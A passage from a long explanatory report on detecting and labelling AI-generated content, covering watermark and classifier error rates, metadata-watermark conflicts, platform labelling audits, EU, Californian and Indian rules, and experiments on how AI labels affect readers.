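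Signed metadata already works across companies, and Google's detector covers several partners because they use its watermark. But in late November, OpenAI's tools still looked only for OpenAI's marks, and Anthropic's file checker looks only for Claude's. IPTC expects the Code to let outside developers build automated checks, so that fact-checkers no longer have to upload a picture to one provider after another. The European Commission's guidelines go further than the February deadline, allowing companies to rely on their own detectors only until there is a secure common one that people can run on their own devices.

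### How many flags are right

Suppose a publisher checks 10,000 texts with a detector that finds 90% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones. These assumed rates are rather generous for text. The chance that a flag is correct depends heavily on how many of the texts are marked.

| | 1,000 marked texts | 100 marked texts |
|---|---|---|
| Marked texts flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Unmarked texts flagged | 90 | 99 |
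| Total flags | 990 | 189 |
| Share of flags that are right | 91% | 48% |

The detector has the same error rates in both columns, but the second has so many unmarked texts that the 1% wrongly flagged outnumber the marked texts correctly flagged. A professor who runs every essay through a detector could face this problem. If the professor instead checks a single essay because it cites books that don't exist, a flag would be much stronger evidence.

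Editing makes the detector's flags even less reliable. At the 17% detection rate that Rijo reports for edited text, the detector would correctly flag 17 of the 100 marked texts and wrongly flag 99 unmarked ones, so only about 15% of its flags would be right.

The provider can require stronger evidence before the detector flags a text. Suppose this stricter threshold lowers the false positive rate to 0.1% and the detection rate to 70%. Given 100 marked texts and about 10,000 unmarked ones, the detector would flag 70 texts correctly and about 10 wrongly, so about 88% of the flags would be correct. The stricter threshold is better for accusations against individuals, even though the detector would miss 30 marked texts.

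A correct flag shows only that a text carries the mark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warns that press officers who use Claude to tidy, translate or format their own press releases could end up with an AI mark on them. If people wrote a third of the 900 marked texts that the detector finds and used AI only in these ways, just 600 of the 990 flags, or 61%, would point to texts that an AI system composed. A lower false positive rate wouldn't help, because the detector correctly found the mark in these cases. The professor has to find out what the student used the AI system for, perhaps by looking at earlier drafts.

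United Nations University observes that professors, hiring managers and courts don't read a company's help pages before they act on a result. An explanation of the result therefore has to appear with it. For text, a useful explanation would give the false positive rate and state that proofreading or translation can leave a mark.

### What a missing mark shows

In the first column of the table, the detector leaves 9,010 texts unflagged, and only 100 of them carry a mark. The publisher usually wants to know whether a person wrote a text, and the lack of a flag doesn't show that, because many AI-written texts have no mark.

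Suppose AI systems wrote all 1,000 marked texts and also 2,000 of the 9,000 unmarked ones. The detector would leave about 1,980 of those 2,000 unflagged, along with the 100 marked texts it missed. AI systems would have written 2,080 of the 9,010 unflagged texts, or 23%, compared with 30% of all the texts, so the publisher learns very little from a negative result.

A negative result may be even less informative for Romanian text. OpenAI wrote 500 test prompts in English, translated them into the other 23 official EU languages and measured how often its detector found the watermark in the answers. At a 1% false positive rate, the detection rate ranged from 42.2% in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish. Strengthening the watermark in languages with low detection rates improved detection somewhat in OpenAI's tests. Without that adjustment, the detector would miss more than half of the Romanian texts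 even if nobody had edited them.

For other kinds of content, the causes are more mundane. OpenAI recommends uploading the original file and, for audio, a clip of 10 to 60 seconds. A newspaper that receives a five-second voice message forwarded through three apps can follow neither recommendation.

### Detectors that judge style

Some detectors, such as Pangram, don't need a mark. These classifiers learn from examples what AI-written text tends to look like and estimate whether a new text resembles it. Axios reported in August that the newsletter platform Substack has built Pangram's detection into its service.

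Unlike a watermark detector, a classifier can be useful on text from any model, including one that somebody runs at home. But a positive result shows only that the text resembles AI writing, and people can write like a chatbot without using one. A positive result from a watermark detector shows that the words fit a particular provider's secret pattern better than chance would explain. A person's own writing would fit that pattern so well only by an unlikely coincidence.

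A provider can estimate a watermark's false positive rate with some confidence, whereas a classifier's error rate depends on whose writing it checks. Susser and colleagues worry that people who are learning English could be accused of "sounding like AI" more often than others, and they want this studied for watermarks too. With watermarks, correct detections are probably a greater danger to language learners than false ones, since many learners have good reason to ask an AI system to polish their writing.

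Classifiers also depend on AI systems leaving recognisable flaws. Some scientists' papers now contain references to works that don't exist, and the preprint site arXiv treats these as grounds for banning authors. Susser and colleagues expect this clue to disappear as models improve. When the EU Code came out, its drafters did not consider detection without marks mature enough to meet the law's standards. A classifier's result gives an editor reason to make enquiries but should never be enough for an accusation.

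### Who should hold the detector

A public detector also lets attackers test altered copies of a fake picture until one passes. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) called this the "detection dilemma", which Susser and colleagues summarise as a detection tool becoming less effective as more people get access to it.

A closed detector makes these trials harder, but the public then depends on the provider for results. A company that sells writing tools may be reluctant to confirm that a customer's article came from its model, and if it says the article did not, outsiders without access to the detector cannot check.

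Keeping the detector private also doesn't stop attacks that only require querying the watermarked model, because a provider's customers need access to the model. United Nations University describes research from ETH Zurich, presented in 2024, in which an attacker could learn enough about the pattern from the model's answers to remove it from AI text or put it on human text. This succeeded more than 80% of the time and cost less than $50. The attack worked against particular schemes and may not work against Claude's or OpenAI's.

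Between the two extremes, a provider can limit the number of queries, give the public a plain yes or no, and reserve detailed scores for approved experts. The limits would slow an attacker who needs thousands of trials but hardly affect an editor checking one picture. This compromise seems sensible for pictures. For text, where a wrong answer can deprive a student of a degree, the case for restricting access is stronger, provided that the experts include people who don't depend on the company. OpenAI currently works with a small group of outside researchers, including John Thickstun, who wrote *From Forensics to Ecosystems* with Susser and Vidan.

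Public-key detection might avoid the dilemma. A watermark would have two keys, like a digital signature. The provider would keep the key for writing the mark private and publish the key for detecting it. Anyone could then check a text without sending it to the provider, and nobody could use the published key to forge a mark.

It would not stop removal, however, because an attacker with their own copy of the detector can test as many changes as they like, unobserved. Susser and colleagues report that the practicality of these methods is uncertain and that theoretical results suggest they are unlikely to be very robust. These methods would be most useful where forgery is the main worry, for example if a politician claims that a genuine recording carries an AI mark. A provider could also use two watermarks, one that anyone can check and a sturdier one that only its own detector can find.

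### When metadata and watermark disagree

An editor who runs both kinds of check may get contradictory answers. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*. They generated 500 images with the open model Stable Diffusion XL, added an invisible PixelSeal watermark, and signed them with C2PA metadata in two versions. One version declared that AI had made the image. The other recorded only an edit in a program called "PhotoEditor" and left out the source type. According to the paper, C2PA allows this omission, so the researchers didn't have to break any cryptography.

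The researchers then uploaded one of the images to Content Credentials Verify, a public C2PA validator. The validator displayed the image as AI-generated when it carried the accurate metadata, but as edited by a person, with no mention of AI, when it carried the misleading metadata. In both cases, the only warning was that the validator didn't recognise the issuer of the researchers' home-made certificate. A certificate from a recognised authority would have removed that warning.

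The researchers proposed a simple remedy, which is to run both checks and compare the results.

| | AI watermark found | No AI watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| Valid metadata that declares AI | The two agree | Not a separate case in the paper |
| Valid metadata that doesn't mention AI | The two conflict | The metadata stands alone |
| No valid metadata | The watermark stands alone | No evidence either way |

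The researchers tested this on 3,500 images, made up of seven versions of the same 500: one without any mark, one with only a watermark, the honest and misleading versions, and three more misleading versions that they had compressed, cropped or treated like screenshots before signing. The combined check sorted every image correctly. In the altered versions, at least 90% of the watermark's bits survived, above the 75% they required for detection.

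The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers had added the watermarks themselves and knew which message to look for, while an editor may not know whose watermark to expect. The test also included no camera photographs, so it couldn't show how often the check would report a conflict in a genuine photograph. For example, a photographer might edit one corner of a real picture with an AI tool and export it from a program that fails to record the AI step. The combined check would put this photograph in the category the paper calls "authenticated fake", along with complete fabrications.

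When an image's watermark indicates AI but its metadata does not, neither signal should automatically override the other. If the metadata omits the source type, the editor should rely on the watermark to decide whether an AI system was involved, because a missing source type doesn't rule out AI. The conflict is more serious if the metadata records that a camera captured the scene. The photographer may have retouched the picture with AI, someone may have gotten the camera to sign a fake, or someone may have forged the watermark to discredit a real photograph. The editor should delay publishing the picture, ask the photographer for the original file, and ask the AI provider whether it has a record of the image.

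Nobody is responsible for settling conflicts between metadata and watermarks. Nemecek and colleagues know of no deployed system that does it. They attribute this more to organisation than to technology, since different groups developed the two kinds of mark. The EU Code does not rank either above the other. In practice, whoever designs the display decides. A tool that shows only the metadata favours the signer. A better one would show both results and point out the conflict, without declaring the picture real or fake.

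The researchers also want editing programs to check for an existing watermark before signing a file. This would catch the problem early, but the programs would need access to every provider's detector, which depends on the same connections that the Code requires by February.

### Measuring the flow instead of judging the item

Susser and colleagues propose measuring how much AI-generated content circulates, which would avoid many of these difficulties. They call this an ecosystems approach and contrast it with the forensic approach, which tries to determine where a single item came from.

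The arithmetic shows why a weak detector can still be useful for this. If its error rates are known, anyone can correct for them:

share marked = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

In the example with 100 marked texts, the detector flagged 189 of 10,000, or 1.89%. Subtracting the 1% false positive rate leaves 0.89%, and dividing that by 89% gives 1%, the true share of marked texts. The estimate is correct even though more than half of the flags were wrong. In a real sample of that size, chance would usually move the estimate by no more than about 0.3 percentage points either way.

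A music service could use such figures to see which genres are filling with synthetic songs and adjust its recommendations or payments. A university that learned AI had written a large share of its coursework could change how it sets and marks assignments without accusing anyone of cheating. Susser and colleagues also argue that if nobody used watermarks to punish individuals, people would have less reason to remove them and employees would have less reason to fear surveillance.

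Detection rates in the real world are harder to know than the proposal suggests. Susser and colleagues consider watermark measurements largely calibrated by construction, because the same system inserts the mark and detects it. But that system doesn't control what people do to a text between those two steps. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 texts are marked, but editing has cut the detection rate to 17%. The detector flags 170 of the marked texts and 90 of the unmarked ones, or 2.6% of the total. A researcher who corrected for the false positives but still assumed a 90% detection rate would estimate that 1.8% of the texts were marked, not 10%.

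Trends can also mislead. When Anthropic added watermarks to its older models, the measured share of AI text would have risen even if nobody had changed how they wrote. The figures also leave out models that don't watermark. Outsiders need a representative sample, which only the platform may be able to provide, and a service that profits from cheap synthetic music may not want to publish the result. Susser and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and warn that measuring the flow of AI content could make policymakers complacent about regulating it.

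The proposal would not tell a reader whether a particular picture is synthetic. If a platform announced that 10% of its political pictures were synthetic, the editor would still not know whether the picture of Merz with Epstein was one of them. Merz also could not use an aggregate figure to identify who was responsible for the picture.

But the figure would help the editor interpret a detector's result. The publisher in the earlier example could not tell whether 91% or 48% of flags were correct without knowing how common marked texts were, and the ecosystems approach measures how common such material is. The figure would have to come from similar material, since pictures that anonymous accounts post during an election may be synthetic far more often than pictures on the platform as a whole.

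The case for giving up on judging single items is also much stronger for text than for pictures. Susser and colleagues focus on text, where the evidence is weakest, and accept that forensic analysis of fully synthetic audio may sometimes work. Image watermarks are much stronger evidence, and Lead Stories found one in the earliest copies of the Merz picture. A newspaper that had checked one of those copies would have had good reason not to print it, regardless of what share of pictures on X were synthetic that week.

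## How hidden marks become visible labels

Few people who saw the picture of Merz with Epstein in a feed would have thought to run it through a detector. Readers depend on the platform to check for them and show the result. Platforms are well placed to do this because their software already processes every upload. But turning a mark into a label takes several steps, and if any of them fails, the reader sees what looks like an ordinary picture.

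### A marked file on a platform

Suppose someone makes a picture with Google's Gemini, which adds signed C2PA metadata and an invisible watermark. If they upload the original file to a platform, the platform receives both, but if they upload a screenshot, it receives only the watermark.

The platform then re-encodes the picture into smaller copies that load quickly on phones. These copies usually keep the watermark, but they lose the metadata unless engineers have arranged to carry it over. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) describes this loss as a break in the chain of authenticity. A platform can still label the picture if its software reads the metadata before re-encoding.

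The software also has to interpret the marks it finds. AI tools use different places and formats to record that content is AI-generated, and a watermark needs a matching detector. The platform then decides which signals warrant a label, how to word it, and whether to show it on the picture or behind a menu. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

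People and companies have different reasons to keep or remove the mark. Forgers want to remove it, and honest creators may too. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which labelled posts attracted less engagement. Platforms benefit from knowing which posts are synthetic, for example when they limit spam, but they gain less from telling viewers. They also have a good reason to strip metadata, because doing so protects people who don't realise that their photographs contain their location. But stripping also destroys evidence of AI origin, and an editor who later receives the picture has no say in that decision.

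### What the audits found

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test of the whole path from hidden mark to visible label. In October 2025, reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that its C2PA metadata identified it as AI-generated, and posted it on eight large platforms using the default settings. All eight removed the metadata. Only YouTube showed a notice, which viewers had to open the description to see, and it read "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI. One video can't establish a failure rate, but the mark was intact when the reporters uploaded it. Unfamiliarity with the format is also an unlikely explanation for Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all help to run the coalition behind the standard.

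Indicator ran a larger test that autumn, publishing 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own AI tools. TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool. Pinterest did best with images but caught only 55%.

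When Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI, LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram, the only platform that had not improved, labelled 15 of 105 images. The upload device also affected the result.

IPTC worked out from the results which kinds of metadata three of the platforms seemed to read.

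| AI tool | Where it records AI origin | LinkedIn | Pinterest | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A fairly simple C2PA record | Read | Read | Not read |
| Google | A more complex C2PA record | Read | Not read | Not read |
| Meta AI | Ordinary photo metadata | Not read | Read | Read for some images |

LinkedIn and Pinterest therefore got the same score but missed different companies' content. All three tools used the same IPTC vocabulary to label pictures as synthetic, but they didn't all store the label in the same place. IPTC recommends that AI tools write it in both places. This improvement would take little work and wouldn't require platforms to agree on anything.

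Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a newer test on 21 September 2026, seven weeks after Article 50 took effect. They used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, then uploaded them from an empty account. After 24 hours, Instagram had labelled 14 of the 17, TikTok 10 and X 7. YouTube, where they could upload only the 8 videos, had labelled 5. Altogether, the platforms had labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%.

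Missing marks explain little of the gap. Only the two files from the tool Luma lacked a machine-readable mark, and excluding them, the platforms still labelled only 34 of 52 uploads (65%). Instagram labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI. That is a tiny sample, but the result is unlikely to be luck given Instagram's result in March. YouTube labelled all of OpenAI's content in March but missed an OpenAI video in September.

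The researchers also downloaded their posts wherever the platforms allowed it. Most of the original metadata was gone, but Google's and OpenAI's tools could still detect some of their own marks. TikTok consistently added a C2PA record of its own AI label, so anyone who downloaded a labelled video and posted it elsewhere would pass on at least that information. Platforms could also add a new watermark, but *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft report, warns that watermarking the same content too many times increases detection errors.

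These tests used files that nobody had tried to disguise. To study posts in ordinary circulation, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from the four platforms by searching for AI terms and for risky subjects such as war, floods and politicians. At least two people then judged each post in a random sample of 500. Of the 400 posts found through risky subjects, 43 were deepfakes, and only 14 of those (33%) had a platform label. Across both searches, the deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

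The sample is too small to rank the platforms, and Rijsbosch and colleagues counted a post as synthetic only when they saw clear signs, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. But they also found signs of progress: labelling rates were higher than in earlier studies, and platforms applied more of the labels themselves instead of relying on creators.

Disclosure may be worse in advertising. Resemble AI, which sells detection software, examined Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 509 brands and flagged 3,379 files as containing AI media. Only two disclosed it (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*). The company has an interest in finding a problem, and not every use of AI in an advertisement requires a label. But even if half of its flags were wrong, the disclosure rate would still be close to zero. Brands are easier to identify than many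 people who post fakes, and the AI Act requires them or their agencies, as deployers, to label deepfakes.

### Meta's "Made with AI" label

A platform can also read a mark correctly and still mislead people. In May 2024, Meta began putting the label "Made with AI" on pictures whose metadata indicated AI use. Photographers soon found the label on real photographs they had only lightly edited. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found it on his picture of a basketball game and suspected that a change in how Adobe's software handled cropping had triggered it.

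The photograph of the minister with the tree removed could have been mislabeled in the same way. The editing program's record is true and the platform's software reads it correctly, but "Made with AI" suggests to viewers that an AI system invented the minister. The label would mislead them even with a valid signature and an error-free detector, because the platform applied a statement about one editing step to the whole picture.

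The label was also unfair in a way that better detection wouldn't fix. Photographers who left their metadata intact got the label, while anyone could avoid it by posting a screenshot of a completely fabricated image.

Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info" in July 2024, acknowledging that the old label didn't always match people's expectations or give enough context. In September it moved the label into the post's menu for content that had only been edited with AI, but kept it in view on fully generated content. Photographers who had used AI only to retouch a picture no longer had a label displayed on it that seemed to accuse them of faking it. But "AI info" is vague enough to apply to both a retouched portrait and an invented scene, and a menu is a poor place to disclose that someone has replaced a politician's face. The platform can't tell from metadata alone which edits need a more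 prominent label.

Two years later, Instagram still places some labels out of sight. Among the labelled posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected, 60% of Instagram's labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible. The rest appeared only in a description, one or two clicks away.

In May 2026, YouTube introduced an internal system that detects AI use and labels it. Creators can remove these labels, but not labels based on more reliable signals. Letting creators remove labels makes sense when the dispute is over whether they used AI at all. It would not have helped the photographers who complained in 2024, because they were objecting to labels based on reliable records of trivial edits.

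Meta also has a "High Risk AI" label, which it applies based on how a post might affect its audience. In 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that the company should have applied the label to a post that risked misleading the public on an important matter at a critical time. A mark in a file can't show whether a post carries that risk, so Meta needs people or other software to judge it.

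### The EU's icon and where it goes

The EU's Code of Practice separates generated content from edited content in the label itself. Deployers who sign it must use a label built around the capital letters "AI". The European Commission offers an optional icon in three variants:

- "AI generated", for content that AI made entirely.
- "AI modified", for content that AI changed in part.
- "AI" alone, to which the deployer can add text or a link to more information.

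The law firm Philip Lee gives two examples of modified content: a real photograph in which AI has swapped someone's face for a politician's, and real photographs of an empty flat to which AI has added furniture. Both would get the same icon, although only the first is likely to affect an election. The Code therefore encourages but does not require deployers to say what changed, for instance that AI altered a face. That detail would have addressed many of the complaints about Meta's label.

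The placement rules are stricter. The label must be on the content, or in an overlay that appears to be on it, and nothing may cover it. In a video, it must appear at the start, after any interruption and, where possible, at regular intervals, because viewers may join late or share only a clip. Audio played without a screen must begin with a short spoken notice. A text that needs a label must have it at the top or near the headline.

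Work that is evidently artistic, satirical or fictional falls under a lighter regime. As Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, deployers must still disclose a deepfake, but in a way that doesn't hamper the display or enjoyment of the work. A film can do so in its credits, and an exhibition in its leaflet or on the entrance ticket. This is reasonable for a cinema audience, who know what they have come to see. It works less well when someone posts thirty seconds of a satirical film online, because the clip omits the credits and may no longer look like satire.

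A label hidden in a description would break the Code's placement rules, but those rules bind deployers, not the platforms that distribute their content. In its guidelines, the European Commission wants deployers to take proportionate steps to keep their labels visible when others distribute the content, for example through contracts with distributors. A large advertiser may be able to negotiate this, but a small company posting a video on Instagram has to accept the platform's standard terms.

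The Commission only encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but the Digital Services Act puts stronger pressure on them. For platforms with over 45 million monthly users in the EU, Article 35(1)(k) lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one way to reduce systemic risks, such as threats to elections. Rijsbosch and colleagues stress that this is an expectation and not a direct obligation. Election guidelines published in 2024 also recommend keeping labels when people reshare content.

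The Digital Services Act covers deceptive images however they were made, so it can apply to a clip from a realistic video game that someone presents as war footage. A platform that relied only on AI marks would miss it.

### California and India

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) took effect in the same week of August 2026 as the EU's rules. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains that it covers publicly accessible systems with more than a million monthly users and applies to images, video and audio but not text. Violations cost $5,000 each, and every day counts as a separate violation.

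The Act calls a hidden mark a "latent" disclosure and a label a "manifest" one. Providers must put a latent disclosure in everything the system makes. It has to convey the provider's name, the system and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, as far as this is technically feasible and reasonable. Providers only have to offer the manifest disclosure as an option. Someone making a forgery will decline it, so the manifest disclosure mainly helps people who already wanted to be open.

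A second law, AB 853, as enacted in October 2025, applies to social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users. From 1 January 2027, they must check content for provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, tell users when the data reliably shows that content was AI-generated or captured by a camera, and let users inspect the data. They may not knowingly strip it where keeping it is technically feasible. If platforms comply, the Washington Post's video should keep its credentials and viewers should be able to see them.

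From 2028, makers of cameras, phones and recorders sold in California must let users include a latent disclosure in what they record, and new devices must embed it by default. Over time, this should increase the share of genuine pictures with verifiable origins. But the platform's duty covers only provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard and is still attached to the file when it arrives, which probably excludes a company's private watermark.

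Amendments to India's information technology rules, in force since 20 February 2026, require more of platforms. They cover synthetic audio and visual content that looks or sounds real. Services that offer tools for making such content must label it prominently and, where feasible, embed lasting metadata or another technical record of its origin, including a unique identifier. They may not let users remove the label or the record.

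Social media platforms with at least five million registered users in India must ask users to declare whether an upload is synthetic. They must then use reasonable technical measures to check the answer, and label the content if it is synthetic. A platform that knowingly allows unlabelled synthetic content can lose its legal protection from liability for users' posts. An earlier draft would have required labels to cover at least 10% of the picture, but the final rules require only that labels be prominent. The final rules also exempt routine editing, such as colour correction, that doesn't materially change the meaning.

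| | EU | California | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adds the hidden mark | The provider | The provider of a large system; device makers from 2028 | The service that offers the AI tool |
| Who adds the visible label | The deployer, for deepfakes and some text | The user, if they want one | The service that offers the tool, and large platforms |
| What private users must do | Nothing | Nothing | Answer the platform's question |
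| What platforms must do | Reduce systemic risks, if very large; keeping marks is only encouraged | Find, show and keep standard provenance data from 2027 | Ask users, check their answers and label |

If a private person made the Merz picture with a generator that marks its output and posted it on X, no EU rule would specifically require a label. In California, from January, X would have to display the picture's C2PA metadata, but only if the person had uploaded the original file. In India, the person would have to declare that the picture was AI-generated, and X would have to check the declaration. Of the three regimes, only India's would still require a label if the person posted a screenshot instead.

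India's approach depends on checks that platforms don't yet do well. Someone who forges a picture will probably lie in the declaration too, so the platform has to look for a watermark or judge the picture by its appearance. In the September test, X labelled only 7 of 17 synthetic files, although 15 carried a machine-readable mark. Stricter liability should make platforms try harder, but it could also lead them to label real photographs as synthetic when in doubt, repeating Meta's mistake on a larger scale.

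## What labels change in readers

An audit can show that a platform labelled a picture, but not that the label helped anyone. Suppose the fake picture of Merz with Epstein had carried the words "AI-generated". Transparency would have worked for a reader who noticed the words, understood that an AI system had made the picture, concluded that the meeting probably never happened, and thought no worse of Merz. Researchers have tested some of these steps more than others. Labels are good at telling readers that AI made a picture, but they have small and mixed effects on whether readers believe what it shows, and they often fail to stop it from harming readers' opinion of the person in it.

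### Noticing the label and learning the origin

Whether readers notice labels has been studied least, because most experiments show the label directly to people who have agreed to pay attention. Even then, some participants in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein et al., 2025) said they had at first missed a small banner under the image, although they had only one post to look at. In focus groups for *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker et al., 2025), many people had never noticed AI labels on platforms that already used them.

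People who see a label usually believe it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed Americans policy messages written by an AI model. Of those whose message was labeled as AI-generated, 94.6% believed the label. Of those who saw no label, 31% thought AI had written the message, 39% thought a person had, and the rest were unsure.

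People also believe labels that are wrong. *It Works When It Works*, which reports two online experiments with political images, found that an AI label made people think humans were less involved in making an image, whether or not AI had produced it. If a platform mislabels a real photograph, many viewers will therefore probably accept the mistake.

### From origin to truth

Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one post containing an image that journalists or fact-checkers had found to be both AI-generated and misleading. One post, for example, suggested that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism. Some posts had no label. Others had a process label describing how the image was made, a harm label warning that it could mislead, or a combination of the two.

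Every label reduced belief in the post's claim. In the first experiment, "AI-Generated" reduced it by 0.14 standard deviations. If belief follows a bell curve, that would move a typical reader from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile. "Manipulated" reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations, roughly twice as much. In the second experiment, a label that mentioned both AI and the risk of being misled reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations, which would move the typical reader to about the 37th percentile.

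All of these images were misleading, so any extra doubt counted as an improvement. Höltervennhoff and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish better judgement from blanket suspicion. They showed 1,354 people in the US and the EU the same 24 posts, six for each combination of true or false claim and AI or human-made image. One group saw no labels, a second saw labels on every AI image, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

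Many people in the second and third groups seemed to treat the label as a verdict on the claim. They correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with AI images when the images were labelled, compared with 82.1% when they weren't. But they also rejected more of the true claims with AI images and believed more of the false claims with human-made images. Overall, their ability to tell true from false fell slightly, whereas it should have improved if labels had prompted them to think harder. For a reader with no leaning towards either answer, the drop is roughly equivalent to getting 58% of claims right instead of 59%, and it only just reached statistical significance.

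The experiment therefore measured one of the most feared side effects, that readers doubt true content because it is labeled. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same effect in two experiments with 11,044 people. But *It Works When It Works* found no effect on whether people believed the images' claims. The effects in the other studies are small enough that an experiment could easily miss them.

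Some of this doubt is reasonable. Unlike a photograph, an AI-generated picture of a flooded hospital is not evidence that the hospital flooded, so a reader who learns the picture's origin has only the caption to go on. Höltervennhoff and colleagues had no group that saw captions alone, so their results can't show whether the labels made people unfairly suspicious or only removed support that the picture should never have given.

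That defence doesn't work for headlines, which are not evidence in the way a photograph is. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), an earlier study of 4,976 people in the US and Britain, found that an AI label lowered ratings of headlines by 2.66 percentage points, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or ChatGPT had written it. The label "False" lowered ratings by 9.33 points, so readers did not treat the two labels as equivalent.

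A second experiment helped explain the suspicion. The label did not reduce belief among participants who read that "AI-generated" meant AI had improved the style or written a first draft. It did reduce belief among those who read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and among those who got no explanation. Without an explanation, readers apparently assume the most extreme meaning.

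### Persuasion after a warning

Gallegos and colleagues asked 1,601 people for their views on one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, then showed them a message supporting the policy and asked again. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. On average, the messages moved participants' views by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made a difference of 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Even at the low end of that interval, the label would have reduced the messages' effect by less than a fifth.

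The readers may still have judged well, since an argument for paying athletes is equally good whoever wrote it. But the messages also relied on expert endorsements, which readers might want to treat more cautiously if an AI system had selected them. The label called the AI an expert, which a platform's label would not do, and the researchers had chosen policies on which few people hold firm views. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) similarly found that labels made text seem less accurate and made people less interested in the policy, but did not significantly change their support for it.

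A fabricated confession contains no argument that could stand on its own, so people who know it is fake should ignore it. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether they do. In the first two experiments, participants watched a fictional local official admit to taking a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Some participants saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a deepfake with the same script. Before the video, some read a warning that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". In the second experiment, others read only a reminder that deepfakes exist.

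The table shows how many participants judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General reminder | Warning about this video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, deepfake (second experiment) | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Bribe, real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Meat, deepfake (third experiment) | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Meat, real | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

When a slot machine drowned out the official's admission, only 10.4% judged him guilty based on the video. The specific warning helped, but about half of the people who had read it still relied on the deepfake. Even among participants who had seen a warning and said the video was fake, between 45% and 54% in each experiment still used it to find the person guilty.

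Each group had only 34 to 60 people, and the stories were fictional. Participants may have assumed that a confession, whether or not it was fake, was included in a made-up story for a reason. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

They also worked on a much larger follow-up, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues' *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026). Its two experiments each had 1,250 British participants, who read about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a video of an AI-generated witness accusing a local politician. Those who had read a deepfake warning still thought the politician more guilty than people who had not seen the video. In one version, a voiceover also described the witness as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The warning and the voiceover together removed only about half of the video's effect.

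One explanation is that people want a complete account of what happened. The warning removes the culprit without supplying another, so they keep relying on the original one. If so, a correction should work better when it includes the true story, though these experiments didn't test that.

Politicians can suffer in the same way. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which deepfakes reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected the deception, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. A label on the Merz picture might convince readers that the meeting never took place, but they might still support him less after seeing the picture.

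### The cost to people who disclose

Disclosing AI use can also harm the person who discloses it. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants and found that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), trust fell because using AI seemed less legitimate, even when participants had already suspected it. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk and Karahalios, 2026) adds that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. A law that requires labels can therefore spread the loss of trust more evenly but probably won't remove it.

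The penalty gives people a reason not to disclose that they used AI. LeeYouk and Karahalios interviewed a creator of financial posts for Instagram who used AI to extend magazine images to fit the layout. The creator had never disclosed this, partly because they worried that viewers would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past.

The penalty may also depend on what else readers expect to see. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with human-written Airbnb profiles. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when participants thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles, and most social media feeds are a similar mix.

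Lower trust can be useful if it leads readers to check a text more carefully. LeeYouk and Karahalios cite a study in which detailed disclosures of AI use in news articles led people to check sources more often. The disclosures also reduced trust and subscriptions, although participants had said they preferred detail.

### Effects on unlabelled content

If some pictures carry an AI label, readers may conclude that the rest are real. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, measured this with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each person rated twelve posts, six of them AI-generated or AI-altered. In two of the three groups, three of those six had a label.

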